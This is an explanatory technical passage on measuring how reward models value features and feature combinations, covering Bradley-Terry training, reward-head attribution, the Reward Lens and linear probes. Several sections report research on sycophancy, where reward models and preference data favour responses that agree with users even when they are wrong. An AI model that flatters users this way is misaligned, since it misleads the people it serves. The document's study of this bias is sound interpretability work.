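# How to locate the values of features and feature combinations in reward models

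## What it means for a reward model to value a feature or a combination

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which estimates how much human judges would like the response. Chatbot developers use reward models to pick the best of several candidate answers and, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train a language model to write answers that score well. A chatbot trained this way tends to acquire the properties that raise the score, so researchers want to know what those properties are and how much they raise it.

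A reward model's score alone does not show which features or combinations the model values. In an example from *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the public reward model RM-Mistral-7B assigns 1.23 to a short, accurate answer about the function of mitochondria and −0.92 to a long-winded, less accurate one. The gap could come from accuracy, brevity or both. If both contribute, the model may add a separate amount for each, or it may reward brevity only in accurate answers.

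### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry formula

The training data for a reward model are usually preference pairs. In the standard procedure, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe, a language model writes two answers to the same prompt and a human labeller marks the better one. Nobody puts a number on either answer. The numbers come from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

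P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, and r is the reward. The logistic function σ turns any reward difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and the difference of 2.15 between the two mitochondria answers gives about 0.90. Equivalently, the reward difference is the log-odds of the preference, ln(P / (1 − P)). Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)) over all pairs, which pushes the reward of each preferred answer above that of the rejected one.

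The Bradley-Terry model and the idea of explaining its scores by features both long predate neural reward models. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), Springall assumed in 1973 that a competitor's ability was a linear combination of features. Unlike a league table, a reward model has to score every prompt and response with one network, including those that nobody has compared.

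### From the residual stream to the reward

Most reward models are transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and an MLP block, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the running vector. This account comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

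An ordinary language model ends in a layer that scores every token in its vocabulary. A reward model has a reward head in that place, usually a single linear layer that reads the vector at the last token. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models from the inside, writes it as

r(x, y) = w_r · h(x, y) + b

where h is the final state of the residual stream, w_r is a weight vector of the same length and b is a constant. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, one of the two models that Nadaf examines, h has 4,096 entries. The vector w_r is the reward direction: movement of h along it changes the reward, and movement at right angles to it does not. The head is linear, but the layers that produce h are not.

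### Two assumptions about features

A feature is a property of a prompt or response that the reward model represents, such as length, politeness or agreement with the user. Much work on feature values assumes that each feature is one direction in the space of internal states and that its weight in the reward is constant.

The one-direction assumption comes from research on language models, where it is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates it with pictures of cats. Different cats all push the internal state far along directions such as "furriness" and "pointy-earedness", so their states lie close together. In the formal version in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a feature corresponds to a fixed direction φ, and the projection φ · h(x) measures how strongly the feature is present. *Understanding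 Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates a weak form, in which some features are approximately directions, from a strong form, in which all or nearly all are. The success of simple classifiers that read features off internal states supports the weak form, as does the success of interventions that push the state along one direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings. The word "feature" is loose, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) applies it to any concept or relation that researchers try to measure in internal states or manipulate through them.

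Under the constant-weight assumption, a feature adds the same amount to the reward per unit of strength, whatever the prompt and whatever else the response contains. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, model the value a human evaluator places on a course of behaviour as a sum over features, where each term is the feature's strength times a fixed number for how much the person likes it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives the ideal scalar reward the same form. It also warns that if most of the preferred answers in a dataset are polite or detailed, Bradley–Terry training may raise the weight of politeness or detail everywhere, even on prompts where neither matters. This argument is based on the training objective, not on experiments, but it explains how a network could end up with constant weights that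 its human judges do not have.

If both assumptions held exactly, the value of a feature with direction d would be the single number w_r · d.

### Feature value and conjunctive value

A small example shows what a constant weight can miss. Let A be "the response agrees with the user" and B "the user is right", each either 0 or 1, and suppose that a reward model gives these rewards:

| | User is wrong (B = 0) | User is right (B = 1) |
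|---|---|---|
| Response disagrees (A = 0) | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Response agrees (A = 1) | 0.4 | 2.0 |

The feature value of A is the change in reward when A goes from 0 to 1 and the other features stay fixed. Here it depends on whether the user is right. Agreement changes the reward by 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6 when the user is wrong and by 2.0 − 0.2 = +1.8 when the user is right.

The conjunctive value is the part of the reward for a combination that the sum of the separate effects does not account for. Starting from r(0,0) = 1.0, switching on A alone changes the reward by −0.6 and switching on B alone changes it by −0.8. If the effects simply added up, the reward for both would be −0.4. It is 2.0, which leaves 2.4 unexplained. The general formula is the second difference:

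r(1,1) − r(1,0) − r(0,1) + r(0,0) = 2.0 − 0.4 − 0.2 + 1.0 = 2.4

B changes the value of A by the same amount, since 1.8 − (−0.6) = 2.4. The definition needs extending to cover combinations of three or more features. A linear reward head cannot create conjunctive value by itself. If A and B each always moved the final state by a fixed step, the second difference would be zero, so the 2.4 must arise in the layers below the head.

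The value of agreement averages +0.6 over equal numbers of right and wrong users, but this figure describes neither case, and the value's sign differs between them. The average also depends on the mix of prompts. It is +1.56 when 90% of users are right, zero when 25% are, and −0.36 when 10% are. Two teams could therefore test the same reward model on different prompts and report opposite signs for the value of agreement.

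Human preference data contain patterns of this kind. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how far each response in three public datasets validated the user, and whether the user's claim was valid. Overall, the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable response exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF (crowdworkers' choices, from Anthropic), 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (votes by website visitors) and 1.5 in Community Alignment (choices by annotators from five countries).

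These totals cover very different slices. In Community Alignment, the margin was +4.1 points for valid factual claims and −2.3 for invalid claims about morals or relationships, so the sign changed, as in the example. In Chatbot Arena, the margins for the same two slices were +14.2 and +23.4, so the voters' preference for agreement was stronger where the claim was invalid. Because the slices differ in subject as well as validity, the contrast doesn't cleanly measure the effect of B. The margins also describe the data rather than the reward of any trained network.

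Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, directly measured the rewards for agreeing with a mistaken user. For each question with a mistaken suggestion from the user, they sampled 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. The endorsing responses had the higher mean reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. A value such as −0.6 for agreement with a mistaken user can therefore be an average over many prompts, with positive values on a good share of them. Other features are hard to hold fixed, even with this design. Averaging over 64 responses evens out accidents of wording, but if corrections tend to be longer than endorsements, the difference in mean reward includes the value of length.

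### Baseline, coding and scale

The four rewards in the table determine the feature values, but the weights a researcher reports also depend on how the features are coded as numbers. Each row below reproduces the four rewards exactly, using a constant, a weight for agreement, a weight for the second feature and a weight for the product of the two features.

| Coding | Constant | Agreement | Second feature | Product |
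|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1, second feature "user is right" | 1.0 | −0.6 | −0.8 | 2.4 |
| 0/1, second feature "user is wrong" | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | −2.4 |
| −1/+1, second feature "user is right" | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

In 0/1 coding, the weight of agreement is its value at the baseline, where the other feature is 0. Renaming the second feature so that its 0 and 1 swap moves the baseline and changes the weight of agreement from −0.6 to 1.8. In −1/+1 coding, the weight is half the balanced average, because the feature moves by two units when it switches on, and the product weight is a quarter of the second difference. A published "weight of agreement" therefore means little unless the coding is also reported.

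Scale also matters because Bradley–Terry rewards add as log-odds, not as probabilities. Suppose two features are worth exactly 1 each, with no conjunctive value, and a response competes against a rival with reward 0. The response wins with probability 0.50 with neither feature, 0.73 with either one, and 0.88 with both. The second difference of these probabilities is −0.08, which looks like a conflict even though the features do not interact. The probability curve flattens near 0 and 1, where a small change in probability can correspond to a large change in reward. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) gives an example in which two models assign the same preference probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.9801. These differ by about 0.02, but the corresponding reward margins differ by about 5.3. If both models also give the losing option a 0.02 chance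 against a third, the formula implies that the winner beats the third with probability 0.995 in one model and 0.501 in the other.

For the same reason, counting wins and averaging rewards can give opposite results. Shapira and colleagues point out that annotators may favour agreement in most pairs even though correction has the higher mean reward. For example, if agreement wins nine comparisons with probability 0.55 each and a tenth with probability 0.05, the mean log-odds of agreement winning is about −0.11.

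Reward values also need a conventional unit. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) shows that multiplying all reward weights and the "temperature" of human choice (how noisily people choose) by the same factor leaves every choice probability unchanged. The usual training formula sets the temperature to 1, which makes log-odds the unit, but some reward models are trained in other ways. In Nadaf's tests on pairs about helpfulness, the average gap between the two responses was 6.4 for the Skywork model and 0.08 for ArmoRM, a model that combines 19 separate objectives. A feature value of 0.6 would therefore be minor in Skywork but very large in ArmoRM. Rescaling a model's rewards does not change the ratios between its values, such as −0.6 to +1.8.

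The fitted reward can depend on which responses the labellers saw. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when human preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the best-fitting reward changes with the distribution of responses compared. A feature's value then partly reflects how the developers sampled those responses.

### What comparisons cannot fix

Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, and this limits what the data can teach. Take any function f of the prompt alone and define a new reward r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x). For every pair,

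r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + f(x) − r(x, y₂) − f(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

so every preference probability stays the same, and so does the training loss. Rafailov and colleagues treat two such rewards as equivalent. They also show that both lead to the same optimal policy in RLHF, so the difference has no effect on the ideal chatbot either.

In the running example, B, "the user is right", is a feature of the prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a user who is right raises the value of B from −0.8 to +4.2 for responses that disagree, and from +1.6 to +6.6 for responses that agree. The values of A stay at −0.6 and +1.8, and the second difference stays at 2.4. No number of comparisons between responses to the same prompt can distinguish the original rewards from the changed ones.

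A contrast is the difference between the feature lists of the two responses in a pair. *The Missing Coefficients* shows that choices determine all the weights when the contrasts span every dimension. Let A be 1 when the response agrees with the user, B be 1 when the user is right, and AB be their product. Subtracting a disagreeing response from an agreeing one gives (1, 0, 0) when the user is wrong and (1, 0, 1) when the user is right. Together these two contrasts determine the weights of A and AB. B is the same for both responses, so its entry is always 0 and its weight never affects a comparison. If the data covered only users who are wrong, the weight of AB would be undetermined too.

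The classical theory of paired comparisons has a milder form of the same gap. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes that adding one constant to all the scores changes no winning probability. *ResponseRank* (2025) states that, for a fixed set of items, the scores are determined up to this constant provided that chains of comparisons link all the items. Responses to different prompts are never compared, so each prompt has its own free constant.

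Developers can settle these constants by convention. Rafailov and colleagues mention the practice of shifting rewards so that their mean is zero for each prompt. In the example, with one response of each kind per prompt, this gives B a value of −1.2 for disagreement and +1.2 for agreement, and an average of zero by construction. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) needed comparable scores from several reward models, so in *Helping or Herding?* they added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair. They also note that models trained on labels for single responses, such as ratings of toxicity, do not have this problem. If a network is trained on preferences without such a convention, a researcher can still calculate a value for B from its rewards, but another network with a different value for B would fit the preferences equally well.

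Prompt-only terms also affect what counts as a combination. Suppose B is replaced with a feature C, "the response takes the correct side", which is on when the response agrees with a user who is right or disagrees with one who is wrong. Agreement is worth 0.6 and correctness 1.2, with nothing extra for having both. Agreeing with a wrong user then gains 0.6 and loses 1.2, a net −0.6, while agreeing with a right user gains both, +1.8. These values of agreement are the same as before, so every preference is unchanged, but there is no longer a conjunctive value. The rewards under this description differ from those in the table only by one constant for wrong users and another for right users. The second difference in A and C, computed from the table's rewards, is 0.8 rather than 0 because it compares responses to different prompts and so includes the prompt-only term. The second difference in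 A and B isn't affected by that term, since it subtracts one same-prompt comparison from another.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) fitted an additive description of this sort to human choices. GPT-4 labelled about 15,000 pairs of responses for 23 features, and a logistic regression gave each feature one weight. Matching the user's beliefs and being truthful each made a response more likely to be preferred, all else equal. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Constant weights on well-chosen features can therefore predict choices almost as accurately as a large preference model, although similar accuracy does not show that the two models agree on individual pairs.

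Preferences alone cannot distinguish "agreement, with a bonus when the user is right" from "agreement plus correctness", but a reward model's internal states can offer evidence. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared agreement with true claims and agreement with false claims inside language models, using questions that the models could demonstrably answer correctly. In layers 2 to 10 the two had almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, and from layer 30 it partly recovered. If a reward model formed similar directions and kept them separate up to its last layer, "agrees with a user who is right" would reach the reward head as a single feature, which the head could weight separately.

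## Splitting the reward across layers and components

The reward head is linear and the residual stream is a running sum of component outputs, so a researcher can split any reward into a contribution from each component. The split needs no labelled features or further training, so it is a natural first step. Nadaf reports that it takes about ten seconds per preference pair for an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU.

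### The sum over components

The procedure starts with the weight vector w_r from the head. The researcher runs the model on a prompt and response and records, at the last token, the vector that each attention and MLP block adds to the residual stream. If e is the token embedding with which the stream begins, and a_ℓ and m_ℓ are the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks in layer ℓ, the state after the last layer is

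s = e + Σ_ℓ (a_ℓ + m_ℓ)

Most transformers normalise this state before the head reads it. Llama models, including Skywork and ArmoRM, divide s by its root mean square ρ (the square root of the average squared entry) and multiply each entry by a learned gain γ. The result is the h in the head's formula. The gain is the same for every input, so the researcher can fold it into the weights once, as w = γ ⊙ w_r, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The reward is then

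r = (w · e + Σ_ℓ w · a_ℓ + Σ_ℓ w · m_ℓ) / ρ + b

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the same identity for the difference between two answer scores in a language model, where the method is called direct logit attribution. Each term, divided by ρ, is the attribution of one component. A model with 32 layers has 65 components, one for the embedding and 64 for the blocks.

A toy model with only two entries in its residual stream shows the arithmetic. Let w = (1, 0), so that projecting a vector onto w picks out its first entry, and let e and b be zero. Three components write the following vectors for a preferred and a rejected response:

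| Component | Output, preferred | Output, rejected | Attribution, preferred | Attribution, rejected | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | (1, 3) | (1, 3) | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| First MLP | (2, 2) | (3, 5) | 0.4 | 0.3 | +0.1 |
| Second MLP | (4, −4) | (−2, 6) | 0.8 | −0.2 | +1.0 |
| Total | (7, 1) | (2, 14) | 1.4 | 0.2 | +1.2 |

The root mean square is √((49 + 1)/2) = 5 for the preferred response and √((4 + 196)/2) = 10 for the rejected one, so the attributions are the first entries divided by 5 and by 10. The second MLP accounts for 1.0 of the 1.2 reward gap.

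### The Reward Lens and crystallisation depth

The same projection also works partway through the network. Nadaf's "Reward Lens" takes the residual stream s_ℓ after layer ℓ and computes

RewardLens_ℓ = w_r · s_ℓ + b

This tool is based on the logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The logit lens applies a language model's output layer to its intermediate states to find what the model would predict if computation stopped there.

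For a preference pair, the lens measures the gap between the preferred and rejected responses at each layer. From one layer to the next, the gap changes by exactly what the layer's two blocks add along w_r, so the lens is a running total of the component terms, without the division by ρ. The crystallisation depth is the first layer at which the gap has the same sign as the final gap and at least half its size, expressed as a fraction of the network's depth. Nadaf leaves it undefined when the final gap is close to zero. In the toy model, treating each row as a layer, the unscaled gap goes from 0 to −1 to 5. The preference crystallises at the second MLP, where the gap first reaches 2.5, half its final value. The definition records only the first crossing, so the gap may fall below half again at a later layer.

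### Results for two 8B reward models

Nadaf applied both tools to Skywork and ArmoRM, which each have 32 layers, in a single-author preprint of April 2026. Nadaf tested each model on about 695 pairs from RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models, with 200 pairs each for helpfulness, safety and correctness and 95 for verbosity. The table gives the mean crystallisation depth, its standard deviation across pairs, and the mean size of the final gap.

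| Pairs about | Skywork depth | Skywork gap | ArmoRM depth | ArmoRM gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

On Skywork, the gap typically reached half its final size at about layer 29 of 32, regardless of the pair's subject. Nadaf considers this consistent with a single preference mechanism near the output. On ArmoRM, the gap reached that point earlier and at more variable depths, which Nadaf attributes to the model's 19 objectives.

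The size of the final gap may also explain the ArmoRM figures. The four mean depths fall in the same order as the four mean gaps, from safety (0.78, with a gap of 0.10) down to correctness (0.64, with a gap of 0.02). When the final gap is small, an ordinary fluctuation in an early layer can exceed half of it, which lowers the average depth and increases the spread. Four averages are too few to confirm or rule out this explanation, and the Skywork figures show no such pattern. The ArmoRM lens also uses the plain mean of the 19 objectives' weight vectors and omits the gate that weights them differently for each prompt, so it traces a direction that the model does not use.

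For component attribution, Nadaf ranked the components in each pair by the absolute size of their terms and counted how often each one made the top ten. The last MLP made the top ten in at least 192 of 200 pairs for both models on all three subjects tested (helpfulness, safety and correctness). With equal chances for all 65 terms, the expected count would be about 31. On Skywork, the next two most frequent components were also late MLPs, with counts between 186 and 197. On ArmoRM, the second most frequent component made the top ten in only 139 to 152 pairs, and for safety it was the layer 12 MLP. In one Skywork pair about helpfulness, the last three MLPs had terms of 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91, starting with the last.

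The top components also differed little between subjects on Skywork. The reported overlaps imply that any two subjects shared at least nine of their top ten components, compared with six to eight on ArmoRM. This is disappointing for locating feature values, because if the same few blocks write the reward for safety, correctness and verbosity, a high attribution for one of those blocks is very weak evidence of which feature the model is rewarding.

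### Why the late layers stand out

Part of this pattern may come from the growing length of the residual stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured this length in Llama 3.1 language models, including the 8B size from which Skywork derives, and found that it grew rapidly with depth. Relative to that length, blocks in the second half of the network changed the residual stream much less than blocks in the first half, except in the last few layers, whose contributions grew again. Large vectors tend to have large projections, so the last MLPs could have large terms along almost any direction.

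Growth also delays crystallisation, because the Reward Lens skips the normalisation at intermediate layers. Suppose that the state at layer 16 already points in its final direction for both responses but has only a fifth of its final length. The lens would show the full reward gap with normalisation but shows only 20% of it without, so the crystallisation depth comes out later. Nadaf writes that applying the normalisation at every layer does not change the reported depths, but gives no figures. Growth would also help to explain why the two models' curves of gap against depth correlated at 0.81 to 0.85 on the representative pairs Nadaf compared, since any two curves that rise mainly at the end will correlate.

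A second difficulty is that intermediate layers may hold the relevant information in a different direction from w_r. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, the logit lens assumes that an intermediate state is already in the format that the output layer reads. The Reward Lens makes the same assumption about w_r. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens had a bias of around 4 to 5 bits at most layers of the language models it examined. It also found that the statistics of the internal states drifted with depth and often changed sharply at the final layer.

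*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports an example of this drift for preferences. Linear probes, which are simple predictors fitted to the internal states, predicted a language model's preferences at layer 2 with a correlation of about 0.6, but their directions agreed with one another only from about layer 26. A lens that applied the final direction to the early layers would have missed much of this information. Skywork's depth of 0.90 therefore shows where the preference appears along w_r, but the network may have computed it much earlier.

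*MicroLens* (2026) summarises two corrections developed for language models. The tuned lens learns a separate linear map and offset for each layer. The J-lens multiplies the state by the average Jacobian from that layer to the top, a matrix that describes how small changes at the layer affect the final state. A reward model could use the J-lens idea by replacing w_r in the lens with J_ℓᵀ w_r, where J_ℓ is the average Jacobian from layer ℓ. This is the direction at layer ℓ along which a small change moves the final state most strongly along w_r, on average.

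### The final normalisation

The split of the reward is exact only for the ρ that the model computed on that input. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes the usual approach, which is to treat the scale as a constant. The output stays the same, and the normalisation becomes a linear operation that a researcher can apply to each component separately.

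The resulting terms do not measure how much the reward would drop without a component, because removing one changes ρ and so rescales all the other terms. In the toy model, the first MLP has an attribution of 0.4 for the preferred response. Without its output, the final state is (5, −1), the root mean square falls from 5 to 3.61, and the reward is 1.39, a drop of only 0.01. For the second MLP, the attribution is 0.8 and the drop is 0.67.

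In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues measured this discrepancy for every attention head in the language model GPT-2 Small. They subtracted each head's output from the final state, recomputed the normalisation and compared the change in the correct token's score with the head's attribution. The average difference was 49% of the average size of the direct effect, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%. They then fine-tuned a version of the model in which a fixed scaling replaces every normalisation layer, and the difference fell to zero.

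This happens because the normalised state depends only on the direction of s. Doubling every entry of s also doubles ρ and leaves the reward unchanged. A component that only lengthens the state therefore has no effect on the reward, but the split still gives it a share. *READ* (2026) found that, in a video classifier with this kind of normalisation, 32–44% of the readout direction lay along the state itself and so had no influence on the score. To correct this, it credits each block with the gradient of the score, averaged over the path from the state before the block to the state after it.

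Ignoring the normalisation does not always change the conclusion. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared projections that skip it with direct effects that include it, on a task in which the model completes a range of years. The two sets of results had the same pattern but different magnitudes. None of these three experiments used a reward model.

Comparing two responses is more complicated because each has its own scale, ρ. In the toy model, the attention block writes the same vector for both responses but contributes 0.1 to the gap, because the rejected response has twice the scale. The first MLP writes 2 along w for the preferred response and 3 for the rejected one, so it contributes −1 to the gap before scaling and +0.1 after these values are divided by 5 and 10 respectively. Whether a component appears to favour the preferred response can thus depend on whether the researcher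 divides by the scale.

It is unclear from Nadaf's account whether the library scales the terms for the final normalisation. Nadaf describes the normalisation as conceptually absorbed into w_r and gives an attribution formula that uses unscaled projections. Nadaf also states that the sum of the terms plus b should match the model's own reward to floating-point precision, but unscaled terms would normally fail that test in a model with a final normalisation. Anyone who repeats the analysis can run this check on a few responses and, if it fails, multiply by the gain and divide by ρ.

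### Passing on a value that earlier layers computed

Attribution credits an amount along w_r to the last component that wrote it. Suppose an early MLP detects a false claim and records it in a direction orthogonal to w_r. A late MLP reads that direction and writes −2 along w_r. Attribution assigns the whole −2 to the late MLP and none to the early one, although the reward depends on both. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* makes the same distinction between the last writer of a contribution and its source, and separately traces how information passes between components.

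Recording only at the last token adds to the problem, because the sum has no terms for computation at earlier tokens. If the false claim is in the middle of a long response, the blocks that detect it probably do so at the tokens of the claim, and a later attention block carries the result to the last token. Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama models, skipping layers in the second half of the network at earlier tokens had little effect on predictions for later tokens. If this also holds for reward models built from Llama, most information about the response reaches the last token during the first half of the network, well before the layers where Nadaf's attributions are largest.

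A component's term is also a net amount, so it may be small even when larger contributions cancel within it. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) splits a layer's attribution further, into features. In one example from a language model, the final layer contributed +0.7 to the difference between two token scores. Within that layer, features for verification and checking contributed +3.5, and other features offset most of this. In a reward model, a block that adds 3 for correctness and subtracts 3 for length would have an attribution of zero.

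For these reasons, Nadaf recommends attribution for exploration only, and reports that it did not predict which components mattered when their outputs were replaced.

### What a combination has to do to affect the reward

The earlier layers affect the reward only by changing the final state along w_r. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, used this fact to edit eight public reward models without changing any of their layers. They paired good answers with rewrites that each had one deliberate flaw, such as an unsupported appeal to authority. For each kind of flaw, they took the pairs in which a model had scored the flawed answer higher and averaged the difference between the two final states. They then subtracted from w_r its component along the directions of these averages, multiplied by a strength chosen on separate data.

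The share of test pairs in which the good answer received the higher reward rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points on the targeted kinds of flaw. For the 8B Skywork model, it rose from 65.9% to 84.4% on those flaws and fell from 91.2% to 89.6% on the other kinds. The mistaken rewards therefore depended substantially on differences along w_r that a few directions could capture. The edit does not identify which components wrote those differences.

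The same constraint applies to combinations. Write h₁₁ for the normalised final state when features A and B are both on, h₁₀ when only A is on, and so on. Because the head is linear, the second difference of the reward is

r(1,1) − r(1,0) − r(0,1) + r(0,0) = w_r · (h₁₁ − h₁₀ − h₀₁ + h₀₀)

The vector in brackets is the part of the final state that is specific to the combination. If it is zero or at right angles to w_r, the combination has no conjunctive value. A network can therefore have a distinct representation of "agrees with a user who is right" that adds no reward of its own. In the earlier agreement example, a conjunctive value of 2.4 requires this vector's projection onto w_r to be 2.4.

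This vector also splits across components. A researcher can compute each component's attribution in all four cases and take the second difference. These second differences add up to the second difference of the reward. A component with a large second difference writes the conjunctive value, though an earlier component may have computed it.

The final normalisation can also create conjunctive value by itself. In the two-entry toy model, suppose that the state is (1, 1) with neither feature, that A always adds (6, 0) and that B always adds (0, 6). Before normalisation the two effects simply add up. The four rewards are:

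| | B off | B on |
|---|---|---|
| A off | 1 / 1 = 1.0 | 1 / 5 = 0.2 |
| A on | 7 / 5 = 1.4 | 7 / 7 = 1.0 |

The second difference is 1.0 − 1.4 − 0.2 + 1.0 = 0.4, so A is worth 0.4 without B and 0.8 with it. B also lowers the reward by 0.8 when A is off, even though its step is at right angles to w. In a state with thousands of entries, a single feature would usually change the length far less. A researcher can measure the effect by recomputing the four rewards with ρ fixed at its value in one of the cases. Any remaining second difference comes from the attention and MLP blocks.

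## Finding the value of a named feature with linear probes

Splitting the reward across components shows where it enters the residual stream, but not which property of the response caused it. If a researcher has a property in mind, such as length or hedging, a linear probe can connect it to the reward. The researcher collects pairs of responses that differ in the property, uses the average difference between their final states as a direction, and compares this direction with w_r. Removing the direction from the states then shows how much the rewards depend on it.

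### From pairs of responses to a direction

Suppose that the feature is length. The researcher takes many questions, writes a long and a short answer to each, and keeps everything else as similar as possible. For every answer, the researcher records h, the final state that the reward head reads. If h̄₊ is the mean state of the long answers and h̄₋ that of the short ones, the difference-of-means probe is

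δ = h̄₊ − h̄₋,  p = δ / ‖δ‖

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the vector δ. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, chose this method because it had detected concepts better than its rivals in AxBench, a benchmark for such methods.

Because the head is linear, the mean rewards of the long and short answers differ by exactly

r̄₊ − r̄₋ = w_r · δ = ‖δ‖ (w_r · p)

This is the average feature value over the pairs. A researcher who wants only this number can score the answers and subtract, without looking inside the network. The probe also gives a direction, which the researcher can look for in other responses or remove. The formula shows that the cosine between p and w_r does not determine the value by itself, since a feature with a small cosine can still have a large value if it moves the state a long way.

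To remove the direction, the researcher applies a null-space projection:

h_null = h − α (p · h) p

Setting α = 1 removes the entire component along p. For several probes, Fein and colleagues first make the directions perpendicular with the Gram–Schmidt procedure, so that the projection removes any overlap only once. If the head is linear, replacing w_r with w_r − α (w_r · p) p gives the same rewards without changing the states. The *HARVE* edit described earlier works this way.

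Here is an example with two entries in the final state. Let w_r = (1, −0.5) and b = 0.

| | Short answers | Long answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean state | (2, 2) | (5, 6) | (3, 4) |
| Mean reward | 1.0 | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| Projection onto p | 2.8 | 7.8 | +5.0 |
| Mean state after removal | (0.32, −0.24) | (0.32, −0.24) | (0, 0) |
| Mean reward after removal | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 |

Dividing the difference (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives p = (0.6, 0.8), and w_r · p = 0.2. The feature value is 5 × 0.2 = 1.0, although the cosine between p and w_r is only 0.18.

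The zero in the last row is no evidence that the method works. On the pairs that define the probe, full removal always brings the mean gap to zero, whatever the pairs have in common. A meaningful test needs new responses, and it should check what else has changed. Suppose that correctness moves the state by (1, 0) and is therefore worth 1.0. After the removal it is worth 1.0 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88, because correctness overlaps with p. In general, if a feature moves the state by u, removing p changes its value from w_r · u to

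w_r · u − (w_r · p)(p · u)

### Features that the head ignores

If w_r · p = 0, removing p from the final state doesn't change any reward, even if the probe detects the feature reliably. A successful probe therefore shows that the final state contains the feature, but not that the reward model values it.

This limits what we can learn from MRMBench, a benchmark by Huo and colleagues. They froze a range of public reward models and trained a linear classifier on the final state of each to predict human labels for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In the two-class version, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 79.6% accuracy, ranging from 69.9% for coherence to 91.1% for complexity. No model ranked high on all six properties.

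Some of the high accuracies may reflect imbalanced labels more than what the models represent. The classifiers for five reward models with 2 to 8 billion parameters all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity. They would get this score by always choosing the more common label if that label made up 90.9% of the test set.

Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models on different amounts of preference data and used each one to train a chatbot. For every property, classifier accuracy and the chatbot's win rate correlated above 0.8. More training data could have raised both, so the correlation doesn't show that the reward head uses the directions the classifiers found.

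Their second method, inference-time probing, groups the final states of labelled responses into clusters and measures the distance from a new response to each cluster's centre. They interpret a small distance to the harmlessness clusters, for example, as a sign that the reward relies on harmlessness. But two responses at the same distance can have very different rewards, because the distance weights all directions equally and the reward head uses only the component along w_r.

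The distances did help identify unreliable rewards. When Huo and colleagues discarded training samples far from every cluster, the resulting chatbot had a win rate of 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of samples at random.

### Length in five reward models

Fein and colleagues applied the full procedure to five public reward models. Three are Skywork V2 models, built on Llama 8B, Qwen 8B and Qwen 0.6B, and are newer than the Skywork model Nadaf tested. The other two are a Llama 8B model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) and an older model from OpenAssistant based on DeBERTa.

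The length probe uses GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A language model attempted each problem 100 times, and one correct and one incorrect solution were kept. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be much more verbose. The original correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the verbose ones 477. The probe is the mean state of the verbose correct solutions minus that of the original correct ones.

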